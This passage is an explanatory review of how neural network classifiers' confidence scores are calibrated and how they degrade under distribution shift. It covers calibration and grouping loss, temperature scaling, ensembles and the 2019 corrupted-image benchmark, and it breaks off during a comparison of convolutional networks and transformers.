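# Calibration and informativeness of neural network classifiers under distribution shift in vision and language

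## What calibrated and informative scores are, and how a change of data affects them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by animal species, skin lesions into benign and malignant, or product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. For images and text, the program is now usually a neural network, which learns to sort from labelled examples. With each answer, the network outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is right. Organisations use these scores to make decisions. A hospital may let software file the scans it marks healthy with confidence 0.99 and send all others to a radiologist. An online platform may automatically remove posts that score above one threshold and send those between that threshold and a lower one to a moderator.

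A rule of that sort depends on calibration, which means that confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. For example, 80% of all answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. The rule also depends on the scores being informative, which means that they differ between cases the model is likely to get right and cases it is likely to get wrong. Developers normally check a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. But if the hospital later buys a new scanner, or the platform's users start arguing about a new topic, the model has to work on inputs unlike those it learned from. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift. How much calibration and informativeness remain after a shift is mostly an empirical question, but a good part of the answer follows from the definitions.

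### Score, true probability and calibrated score

In this field, "the probability" can mean several different numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) say this ambiguity often leads readers to assume that a calibrated classifier's output is the true probability for each individual case, which it need not be. Their notation distinguishes the numbers. Let X be the input, and let the label Y be 1 for a positive case (for example, a patient with cancer) and 0 for a negative one.

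- S, the confidence score, is the classifier's output for X.
- Q = P(Y = 1 | X) is the true probability, given everything in the input.
- C = P(Y = 1 | S) is the calibrated score, the fraction of positives among all inputs that receive the same S.

All inputs with the same score form a level set, and C is the average of Q over that set, written C = E[Q | S]. The model outputs S directly, and we can estimate C by counting labels in each level set. Q cannot be measured in nearly every real problem, because that would take many independent labels for the same input.

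A two-class classifier is calibrated if C = S at every score, that is, if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every s. With more classes, most work follows *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) and looks only at the class the network picks. S is then the highest of the class probabilities, Y records whether the pick was correct, Q is the true probability that it is correct, and calibration again means C = S. Classwise calibration is stricter and requires agreement for each class's probability separately. Joint calibration requires it for the whole vector of probabilities, which takes far more data because, with 1,000 classes, hardly any two images share the same vector. The looser definition doesn't check how probability is divided among the classes the network didn't pick, so the 0.7 that a network gives to "melanoma" can be accurate while its division of the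 remaining 0.3 among other diagnoses is badly off.

### Measuring calibration and correcting it

Scores are continuous, so an exact level set often holds a single test case, and analysts pool neighbouring scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, B₁ to B_M, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

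Here acc is the fraction of correct answers in a bin, and conf is the mean confidence in that bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their 110-layer ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, had an ECE of 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy. LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. They attribute part of the difference to training, because once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

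The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned and how many cases there are. Suppose that half the cases in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 have score 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have score 0.68 and are right 58% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.10. Pooling therefore lowers the measured error, while small samples raise it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone, and the ECE counts any difference from 0.8 as error. With 2,500 answers, the standard deviation is 0.008. Finer bins reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, mention bins with equal numbers of cases as a way to keep the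 estimation error roughly constant across bins, but an ECE from 500 images is still hard to compare with one from 50,000.

Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's scores on held-out labelled data without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs z₁ to z_K by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2. The analyst chooses the T that makes the held-out labels most probable. Dividing by T never changes which output is largest, so accuracy stays the same. On the ResNet above, this scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

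Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies, choosing the steps that minimise the squared difference from the labels. With more than two classes, users fit one such function per class and rescale the results to sum to 1, which can change the predicted class. Isotonic regression reached 4.99% on the same ResNet. Guo and colleagues assumed for all their methods that validation and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under distribution shift.

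The Brier score, the other main measure, is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. For two classes, it is the average of (S − Y)². *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) uses the original version, which sums over all classes and is twice as large when there are two. Ovadia and colleagues divide that sum by the number of classes. Unlike the ECE, every version is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability.

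### A calibrated score can be useless

Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients with a certain complaint have cancer, and a model outputs 0.6 for every one of them. The model is calibrated and its ECE is zero, because its score matches the fraction of patients who have cancer. But since every patient gets the same score, the scores can't be used to decide whom to examine first. Ovadia and colleagues call such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". With many classes, a model that always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence, is uninformative in the same way.

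The clinic's model gives the same score to patients who probably have cancer and patients who probably do not. Scores are more informative the better they separate such cases, and even a very accurate classifier can separate them poorly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy on its task but outputs only 0.2 or 0.7, neither of which is the true probability of any case. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold a score falls, so cases on the same side can share a score even if their true probabilities vary widely.

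To measure how much a score leaves out, statisticians split a proper scoring rule into parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The expected loss is E[d(S, Y)], and each of its parts is also an average distance d between two of the quantities defined above. For the two-class Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)². The calibration loss, E[d(S, C)], comes from scores that differ from the observed frequencies. The grouping loss, E[d(C, Q)], comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. The remaining part, the irreducible loss E[d(Q, Y)], comes from randomness in the labels, and no classifier can remove it.

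*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a short proof for the Brier score. The proof starts from S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y). Squaring both sides and averaging gives three squares and three products. For a fixed input, S, C and Q are constants and Y averages to Q, so both products containing (Q − Y) average to zero. Within a level set, S and C are constants and Q averages to C, so the product of (S − C) and (C − Q) also averages to zero. This leaves only the averages of the three squares. The middle one is the variance of Q within a level set, averaged over level sets, and the last one equals the average of Q(1 − Q).

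Splitting the loss in this way began in weather forecasting. In the early 1970s, Murphy divided the Brier score first into two parts and then into uncertainty, resolution and reliability (the calibration loss). DeGroot and Fienberg extended the two-part form to other proper scores for events with two outcomes, and Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to proper scores in general. These versions compare a forecaster with the base rate, but they don't separate the loss that a better model could avoid from the loss that no model could avoid. Kull and Flach separated the two by including Q in the formula. Tasche credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977, before the term "grouping loss" existed, that a forecaster without calibration loss can still give probabilities far from the true ones.

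### One example in numbers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest what may lie behind the 0.6 at the clinic. Let half of the patients belong to a high-risk group in which everyone has cancer (Q = 1.0), and half to a low-risk group in which one in five has it (Q = 0.2). The average of 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.6, so C = S, and the losses are:

- calibration loss: (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0
- grouping loss: ½ (0.6 − 1.0)² + ½ (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16
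- irreducible loss: ½ (1.0 × 0) + ½ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08

They add up to a Brier score of 0.24, whereas a model that output Q itself would score 0.08. Calling only the high-risk group positive is right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for calling every patient positive.

Suppose that every patient at another clinic has a true probability of 0.6. The same model has no calibration or grouping loss there, and its irreducible loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both clinics therefore have a Brier score of 0.24 and an ECE of zero, even though two thirds of the loss is avoidable at the first clinic and none at the second. To tell the clinics apart, an analyst has to look inside the level set, for instance by splitting it by patient features and counting the cancers in each part.

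Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that C is the best possible function of S under any proper scoring rule. Recalibrating by replacing S with C removes the calibration loss but leaves the grouping loss unchanged, and the grouping loss is zero only if Q depends on the score alone. With many classes, temperature scaling uses all the raw outputs, so it can move some cases between confidence levels, but it still uses no information about the input beyond what the network's outputs retain.

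An example from Kull and Flach shows the limit of recalibration. Eight test cases form two level sets of four, and each model gives every case in a set the same score. One model scores the sets 0.9 and 0.3, another scores them 0.9 and 0.4, and the observed frequencies are 0.75 and 0.5. Summed over both classes, the models' Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.47. Perfect recalibration lowers both to 0.438 but no further, because the set scored 0.9 mixes cases with true probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5. A model that output the true probabilities (Q) would reach 0.375.

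Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023), in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, showed this effect in a real network. They turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into a two-class task with five of the original classes on each side. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on it and recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression until they were nearly perfectly calibrated. Then they regrouped the same images, with six of the original classes in one group and four in the other. The network was markedly underconfident on the six and overconfident on the four. They chose the groups to demonstrate the effect, so the size of the errors may not be typical. However, they fitted the isotonic regression on the test labels, which is the most favorable condition for recalibration.

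### What a single label hides

Datasets usually attach one label to each input, and that label carries little information about Q. If 60% of people would call a blurry picture a cat and 40% a dog, the dataset records only "cat". A majority vote makes the picture seem even less ambiguous, because if 51 annotators each answer "cat" with probability 0.6, "cat" wins more than 90% of the time. So Q for this picture is 0.6 if Y is one person's answer and above 0.9 if Y is the outcome of the vote. Few calibration studies state which definition of Y they use.

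The preprint *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares a temperature fitted to ordinary single labels with one fitted to the full distribution of human labels. It uses two datasets with many labels per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, where people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. The predictions are evaluated by Brier score, which here is their squared distance from the human distribution. The single-label temperature did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and so did isotonic regression fitted to single labels. For temperature scaling, fitting to single labels worsened the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003 on the photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 on the sentence pairs. The temperature fitted to the human distribution was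 about 1.3 times the single-label temperature for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times for text.

Some of the gap on text may have other causes. Dogah fitted the better temperature on half of the test items and evaluated it on the rest, but the ordinary temperature came from a separate validation set, so any difference between those sets also affects the comparison. The models were right only 50 to 53% of the time on one of the two groups of sentence pairs, and the largest had 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, the gap was in the same direction in every case. Using a single label loses little on photographs of everyday objects, but when people read a sentence differently, a model tuned to majority labels ends up more confident than the people who supplied them.

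### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the true probability of each label given the input stays the same. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, write this as P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X) with P_s(Y | X) = P_t(Y | X), where s marks the source of the training data and t marks the target, the data on which the model is used. An example is a clinic that begins to see older patients, provided that the input contains everything about age that matters for the diagnosis. Ovadia and colleagues also count blurred and noisy photographs as covariate shift, because the object in the picture is the same. This fits the definition, but blur removes detail, so the true probability can be lower given the blurred picture than given the sharp one, and the training data may contain no similar pictures from which to learn it.

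Label shift is a change in the class frequencies while the inputs typical of each class remain the same. It also alters Q. Suppose that cancer becomes rarer at the clinic and the share of positives falls from 60% to 30%, while patients with cancer look the same as before and so do healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the true probability in the low-risk group drops from 0.2 to about 0.07, and that group grows to three quarters of all patients. A model that still outputs 0.6 now overstates the probability by a factor of two.

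Concept shift means that Q changes for the same input for reasons other than class frequencies, for example when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease or a slang word turns from an insult into praise. Old labels then no longer match the current task. In practice the shifts occur together, and without new labels it can be impossible to tell which of them has happened. Covariate shift is the mildest in theory, because everything the model could have learned about individual inputs remains true, but calibration can still fail.

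### Why covariate shift can break calibration

The reason lies in the definition of C. For a given score s,

C(s) = Σₓ Q(x) × P(x | S = s),

where the sum runs over the inputs in the level set. A trained model gives each input the same score before and after the shift, so the level set has the same potential members. Under covariate shift Q(x) is fixed too. The weights P(x | S = s) are free to move, and if members with low Q become more common, the average drops while the score stays put. Dong and colleagues prove the general statement: C is unchanged if and only if the average of Q over the level set is the same before and after.

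In the clinic example, if the mix of patients shifts from 50:50 to 20:80 and the risk in each group stays the same, the calibrated score becomes 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The model still outputs 0.6. The table gives the losses for this shift and for one in the opposite direction.

| High-risk : low-risk | Score S | Calibrated score C | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
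|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 20:80 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.0576 | 0.1024 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| 80:20 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.0576 | 0.1024 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

In the last row, the Brier score is better than before the shift, although calibration is worse. The high-risk group has no randomness in its labels, so the irreducible loss falls by 0.048 as that group grows. The grouping loss falls by 0.0576 because the level set is less evenly mixed. Together, these reductions exceed the new calibration loss of 0.0576. A stable or improved Brier score on new data therefore does not prove that the score is still calibrated. In the 20:80 case, the clinic could collect new labels and recalibrate the score to 0.36, which would lower the Brier score from 0.288 to 0.2304, but the next change in the mix would make the score miscalibrated again.

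How far C can move depends on how much Q varies within the level set. Let w be the factor by which an input becomes more or less common within its level set, here 0.4 for high-risk patients and 1.6 for low-risk ones. Since w averages to 1 under the old mix, the change in C equals the covariance of w and Q within the level set, which gives a limit in terms of standard deviations (sd):

|C_new − C_old| ≤ sd(w | S) × sd(Q | S)

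In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which equals the drop from 0.60 to 0.36. The square of the last factor is the grouping loss of that level set. Grouping loss therefore determines how much damage a covariate shift of a given strength can do, even when it does no visible harm to calibration on the original data. The limit applies only to inputs that could have occurred before the shift, because w has no finite value for entirely new kinds of input.

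If Q depends on the score alone, sd(Q | S) is zero and no reweighting of the old inputs can change C. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a large shift does not change C for this reason. The input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in training and on 0.5 afterwards. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|, so x and −x always have the same score and the same true probability. The inputs that score 0.75 are x = 1 and x = −1, and both have Q = 0.5. The shift moves inputs from one side of zero to the other, but C at this score stays at 0.5, so the classifier is equally overconfident there on both datasets.

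Even if C stays fixed at every score, ECE can change, because a shift also alters how often each score occurs. A model that is well calibrated at scores around 0.6 and overconfident around 0.95 will have a higher ECE on data that produce more scores around 0.95. Recalibrating properly on the original data prevents this, as long as C stays fixed.

The clinic's problem has a different cause and is harder to notice. No patient in the 20:80 mix is unusual, so a filter for unfamiliar inputs would let all of them through. The distribution of scores does not change either, because every patient still gets 0.6. If the scores had been calibrated within each risk group, the new mix would have done no harm, which is one reason to check calibration in many subgroups. Without such a check, the clinic learns of the change only when the new patients' diagnoses come in.

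## The 2019 benchmark on corrupted images and unfamiliar text

Before 2019, the best-known evidence on recalibration was encouraging, but it came from test data of the same kind as the training data. Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on six image collections and four text tasks, where most networks started with an ECE between 4 and 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it lowered the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. It also lowered the ECE from 6.63% to 1.84% for a network that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and from 8.02% to 4.11% for one that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The method failed only on a set of Reuters articles, where the ECE was already below 1%.

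Guo and colleagues also tried a version of temperature scaling with a separate factor for each class, and the fitted factors came out nearly equal, so on familiar data a network's raw outputs were mostly too large by one common factor. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar but less complete improvement. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.46% to 1.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.28% to 4.27% on CIFAR-100. However, foggy photographs may need a different temperature from clear ones.

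### How the benchmark worked

Ovadia and colleagues ran, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They trained every model on clean data and tested it on the clean test set and on increasingly distorted copies. The simplest test used LeNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They rotated the digits by increasing angles or shifted them sideways, with pixels that left one side of the frame reappearing on the other.

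For images, the 2019 benchmark used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It applied 16 types of distortion to the test images, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The original labels still apply, so accuracy and calibration keep their usual meaning.

They compared seven ways of producing a confidence score:

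- The plain network uses its highest class probability as it stands.
- Temperature scaling uses a temperature fitted on clean validation data.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network, here at prediction time as well as in training, and averages the outputs of many such passes.
- A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks of the same design, each trained on all the training data from a different random start.
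- Stochastic variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight of the network in place of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from those distributions.
- Last-layer dropout applies dropout only just before the final layer.
- Last-layer variational inference likewise treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain.

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation and storage of a single network. Dropout needs no extra storage, but its 128 passes per photograph take 128 times the computation at prediction. The last-layer methods need little more computation or storage than the plain network.

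### Accuracy and calibration on corrupted photographs

On both collections, accuracy fell and ECE rose as the corruption became stronger. At low strengths the methods had similar, low ECEs. At higher strengths the ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy. The results also varied more between kinds of corruption as the strength increased.

Ovadia and colleagues plotted these results by corruption strength, but their tables give only quartiles over all corrupted test sets, and no accuracies. Most of the sets with an ECE above the upper quartile are presumably the strongly corrupted ones.

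| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE in %: lower quartile / median / upper quartile | ImageNet ECE in %: lower quartile / median / upper quartile | CIFAR-10 median Brier score | ImageNet median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 0.349 | 0.754 |
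| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 | 0.299 | 0.667 |
| Variational inference | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7 | no result | 0.363 | no result |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2 | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3 | 0.416 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8 / 13.5 / 27.5 | 6.5 / 10.6 / 14.8 | 0.431 | 0.766 |

(The Brier scores in the table must be sums over all classes, although the paper's formula divides by the number of classes. With ten classes, the divided score could never exceed 0.2.)

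In the ImageNet column, temperature scaling lowers the plain network's ECE by 2.6 percentage points at the lower quartile, 3.0 at the median and 3.5 at the upper quartile. The reduction grows only slightly, while the plain network's ECE nearly triples. On CIFAR-10 the reduction grows from 3.5 to 10.8 points, but an ECE of 18% remains at the upper quartile. These figures compare quartiles, and a given test set may fall at different quartiles for the two methods, but the pattern is what one would expect from a temperature that stays fixed while accuracy drops.

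Still, the scaled networks did better than the plain ones at every quartile on both image collections. Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of Ovadia's co-authors, wrote in a 2020 summary on Google's research blog that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". That is too strong for these photographs, but it does describe the benchmark's test of predicting ad clicks, where temperature scaling worsened the median Brier score on shifted data from 0.385 to 0.391.

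The dropout results show why classifiers should not be judged by ECE alone. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its median Brier score was worse. Both were tested on the same pictures, so the irreducible loss was the same, and dropout probably made the scores better calibrated but less informative. Temperature scaling also had a better Brier score than dropout at all three quartiles on ImageNet, so Ovadia and colleagues' statement that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling holds for ECE but not for Brier score.

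Their most general conclusion was that better calibration on familiar data usually did not mean better calibration on shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied a larger collection of models, 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, and similarly found that a single network's ECE on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. The result depends partly on the measure. When they instead used the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, the errors of CIFAR-10 models on familiar and shifted images were strongly correlated. The ImageNet models followed two separate trends, depending on the network's design.

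### Why averaging several networks helps

Part of the ensembles' lead follows from arithmetic. Suppose one network gives a blurred picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The ensemble averages these to get 0.65 for "cat", which is below the networks' mean confidence of 0.75 (the average of 0.9 and 0.6). An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, because the highest entry of an averaged list can't exceed the average of the highest entries. Averaging therefore helps when the networks are overconfident but makes underconfidence worse.

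The Brier score improves in any case. For any input and any label,

Brier score of the ensemble = average Brier score of the members − variance of the members' probabilities

If the picture shows a cat, the networks' two-class Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185, and the ensemble scores 0.35² = 0.1225. The difference of 0.0625 is the variance of the probabilities the networks gave to "cat", 0.9 and 0.4. If the picture shows a dog, the networks average 0.485 and the ensemble scores 0.4225, so the difference is again 0.0625. The formula holds wherever the input came from, so under any shift the ensemble's Brier score is no worse than its members' average, and it improves on that average by more when they disagree more.

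It also explains why a few members provide most of the benefit. If the networks differ only through independent random starts, the expected gain from M networks is a fraction 1 − 1/M of the gain from an unlimited number. Five networks provide 80% of it, ten provide 90% and fifty provide 98%. Ovadia and colleagues observed this levelling off when they varied the ensemble size on images with increasing Gaussian blur. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, helped further, but most of the improvement came from the first five. They tested ensemble size on only this kind of corruption, though the formula gives good reason to expect the same for others.

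Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10, and the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. But doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many, and they tried only this one enlargement.

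Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one much wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original. Their gains over a single small ResNet were mostly on the same images, with an image-by-image correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

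Abe and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for the ensembles' success, that the members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The members did disagree more on shifted images. But when the individual networks were equally uncertain, they disagreed about as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. Counting disagreements therefore adds little information beyond the members' own scores. Ensembles are still a reasonable choice, and the study confirms that they outperform their individual members. A large network that is equally good can replace an ensemble, although training one isn't always easy.

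### Why the ranking on digits did not carry over

Tests on handwritten digits alone would have favored a different method. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits, but under strong rotation or translation its Brier score was much better than any other method's because its confidence was low. It made far fewer confident mistakes, and its high-confidence predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods. Temperature scaling did worse on shifted digits than every method except the plain network.

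On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, variational inference was only third by median Brier score, behind ensembles and dropout. The comparison is also a little unfair, because to make the method work, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales values inside the network, and replace the activation function. They describe the method as hard to get working on ImageNet and with networks for text. Testing on a small set of centred digits takes little compute and can reveal programming errors, but these results give little reason to choose a method based on such a test.

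### What the newsgroup experiment measured

For text, Ovadia and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and carries a summary forward. It had a single layer of 32 units, which was small even for 2019, and it received at most 250 words of each post. They trained it on the ten even-numbered groups, where the plain version reached 95.5% accuracy. They used posts from the ten odd-numbered groups as shifted data and sentences from a large general text collection as completely foreign input.

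Unlike blur, this shift leaves a classifier trained only on the even-numbered topics with no correct class to choose for a post from an odd-numbered one. In the terms defined earlier, Q is zero for whichever class it picks, so C is zero at every score. A network that must divide its probability among ten classes always gives at least 0.1 to one of them, so no method could be calibrated on these posts, and the ECE would equal the mean confidence.

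Instead of calibration, Ovadia and colleagues therefore reported the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. For most methods, entropy was highest on the foreign sentences, lower on the unfamiliar topics and lowest on the familiar ones. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics. Temperature scaling did not raise entropy there much, which is consistent with its applying the same factor to every post.

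The unfamiliar topics were probably hard to distinguish from the familiar ones. The collection usually lists its topics alphabetically, with baseball right before hockey and cars right before motorcycles. If Ovadia and colleagues kept that order, they trained the classifier on one topic from each pair, and it then had to assign low confidence to texts about the other.

The benchmark also mixed familiar and unfamiliar texts and measured the accuracy of all answers above each confidence threshold. Ensembles did clearly best. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and made more confident mistakes, especially on the foreign sentences. The ranking is informative, but the accuracies depend on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar texts. Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of the familiar texts, of which 98% are classified correctly, and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, which all count as errors.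 Then 71% of the answers above the threshold are right if the two kinds are equally common, and 94% are right if there are ten times as many familiar texts.

A test on bacterial DNA had the same design, with ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. These experiments address a real problem, since users do send classifiers inputs that belong to none of the classes. They do not show whether a text classifier with 0.8 confidence is still right 80% of the time when the subject or style changes but the correct label is still among its classes, for instance when a model trained on film reviews judges reviews of kitchen equipment.

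### Which findings lasted

The finding about temperature scaling has held up best. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), temperature scaling and isotonic regression often improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but both degraded badly under severe corruption, especially noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks pre-trained on satellite images, found that temperature scaling did not help one network under simulated cloud of medium strength. The network's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, because the temperature had been fitted on clear images and could not account for the cloud.

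Newer results suggest that ensembles improve calibration only under some conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* combined several small classifiers trained on top of a pre-trained network. For one pre-trained network, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles of four had an ECE above 16% on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures with convolutional networks trained from scratch, but only about 1 to 2% on corrupted ImageNet pictures with a pre-trained vision transformer. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members. This can happen whenever the members are not overconfident to begin with.

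On text, the ensembles' lead may have depended on the use of a small LSTM. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (*Beyond Deep Ensembles*, 2023) found no benefit from ensembles when adapting DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, to two text tasks with valid labels. They suspect that members that start from the same pre-trained weights end up nearly alike, and by the variance formula above, networks that agree gain nothing from averaging. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the same study ensembles of pre-trained convolutional networks helped even when their members started from the same weights.

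The claim that calibration gets worse under shift regardless of the method holds for some networks but not others. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated the ImageNet test with 19 kinds of corruption in *Beyond Overconfidence*. The ECE of a 50-layer ResNet again rose with each increase in corruption strength, but the ECE of three newer networks with extensive pre-training fell. These networks were underconfident on clean images, and the corruption lowered their accuracy towards their confidence.

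## Newer vision models and the effect of pre-training

The ResNets in the 2019 benchmark were trained only on the training images of the dataset that Ovadia and colleagues tested them on. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a much larger dataset (pre-training) and train it a little further on their own task (fine-tuning). Many newer networks also have a different design. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so works mainly with local patterns. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. If calibration deteriorated under shift only because of how networks were built and trained in 2019, we can infer little from the benchmark about later classifiers.

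### The 2021 comparison of model families

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared seven families of image classifiers. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012. Three families used ResNet-like designs but differed in their pre-training data: BiT used large labelled collections, SimCLR used unlabelled images, and ResNeXt-WSL used social media pictures with their hashtags as labels. ViT and MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolution nor attention, were also pre-trained on large labelled collections. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions.

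Besides corrupted ImageNet photographs, the comparison used three test sets with more natural shifts:

- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that its makers selected because a 50-layer ResNet misclassified them.

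ImageNet-A is an unusual test of calibration because it includes only pictures that a particular ResNet gets wrong. That network's ECE therefore equals its mean confidence, as with the newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics. Networks that make similar mistakes are also at a disadvantage.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. ECE still rose with the strength of corruption, as in 2019, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. For some model families it rose so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy the more serious problem in practice.

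Across the shifted test sets, ECE and classification error rose together within every family. For some families the relation was regular enough to fit a power law, ECE = a × errorᵏ, with a and k differing between families. Some correlation is unavoidable, because random noise in a network's outputs increases both ECE and classification error.

The relation between calibration and accuracy is much harder to establish on photographs like those in the training data. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for temperature-scaled BiT networks, the sign of the slope depended on the number of bins. Small bins add less random error to the ECE of more accurate networks, so using many bins favours those networks. The ranking of the model families was similar under the Brier score, which needs no bins.

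### Convolutional networks against transformers

The two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolution, and Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause of their advantage. But the convolutional networks in their main comparison all had older designs. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that takes much of its training recipe and many details from transformers but has no attention. It also included Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings.

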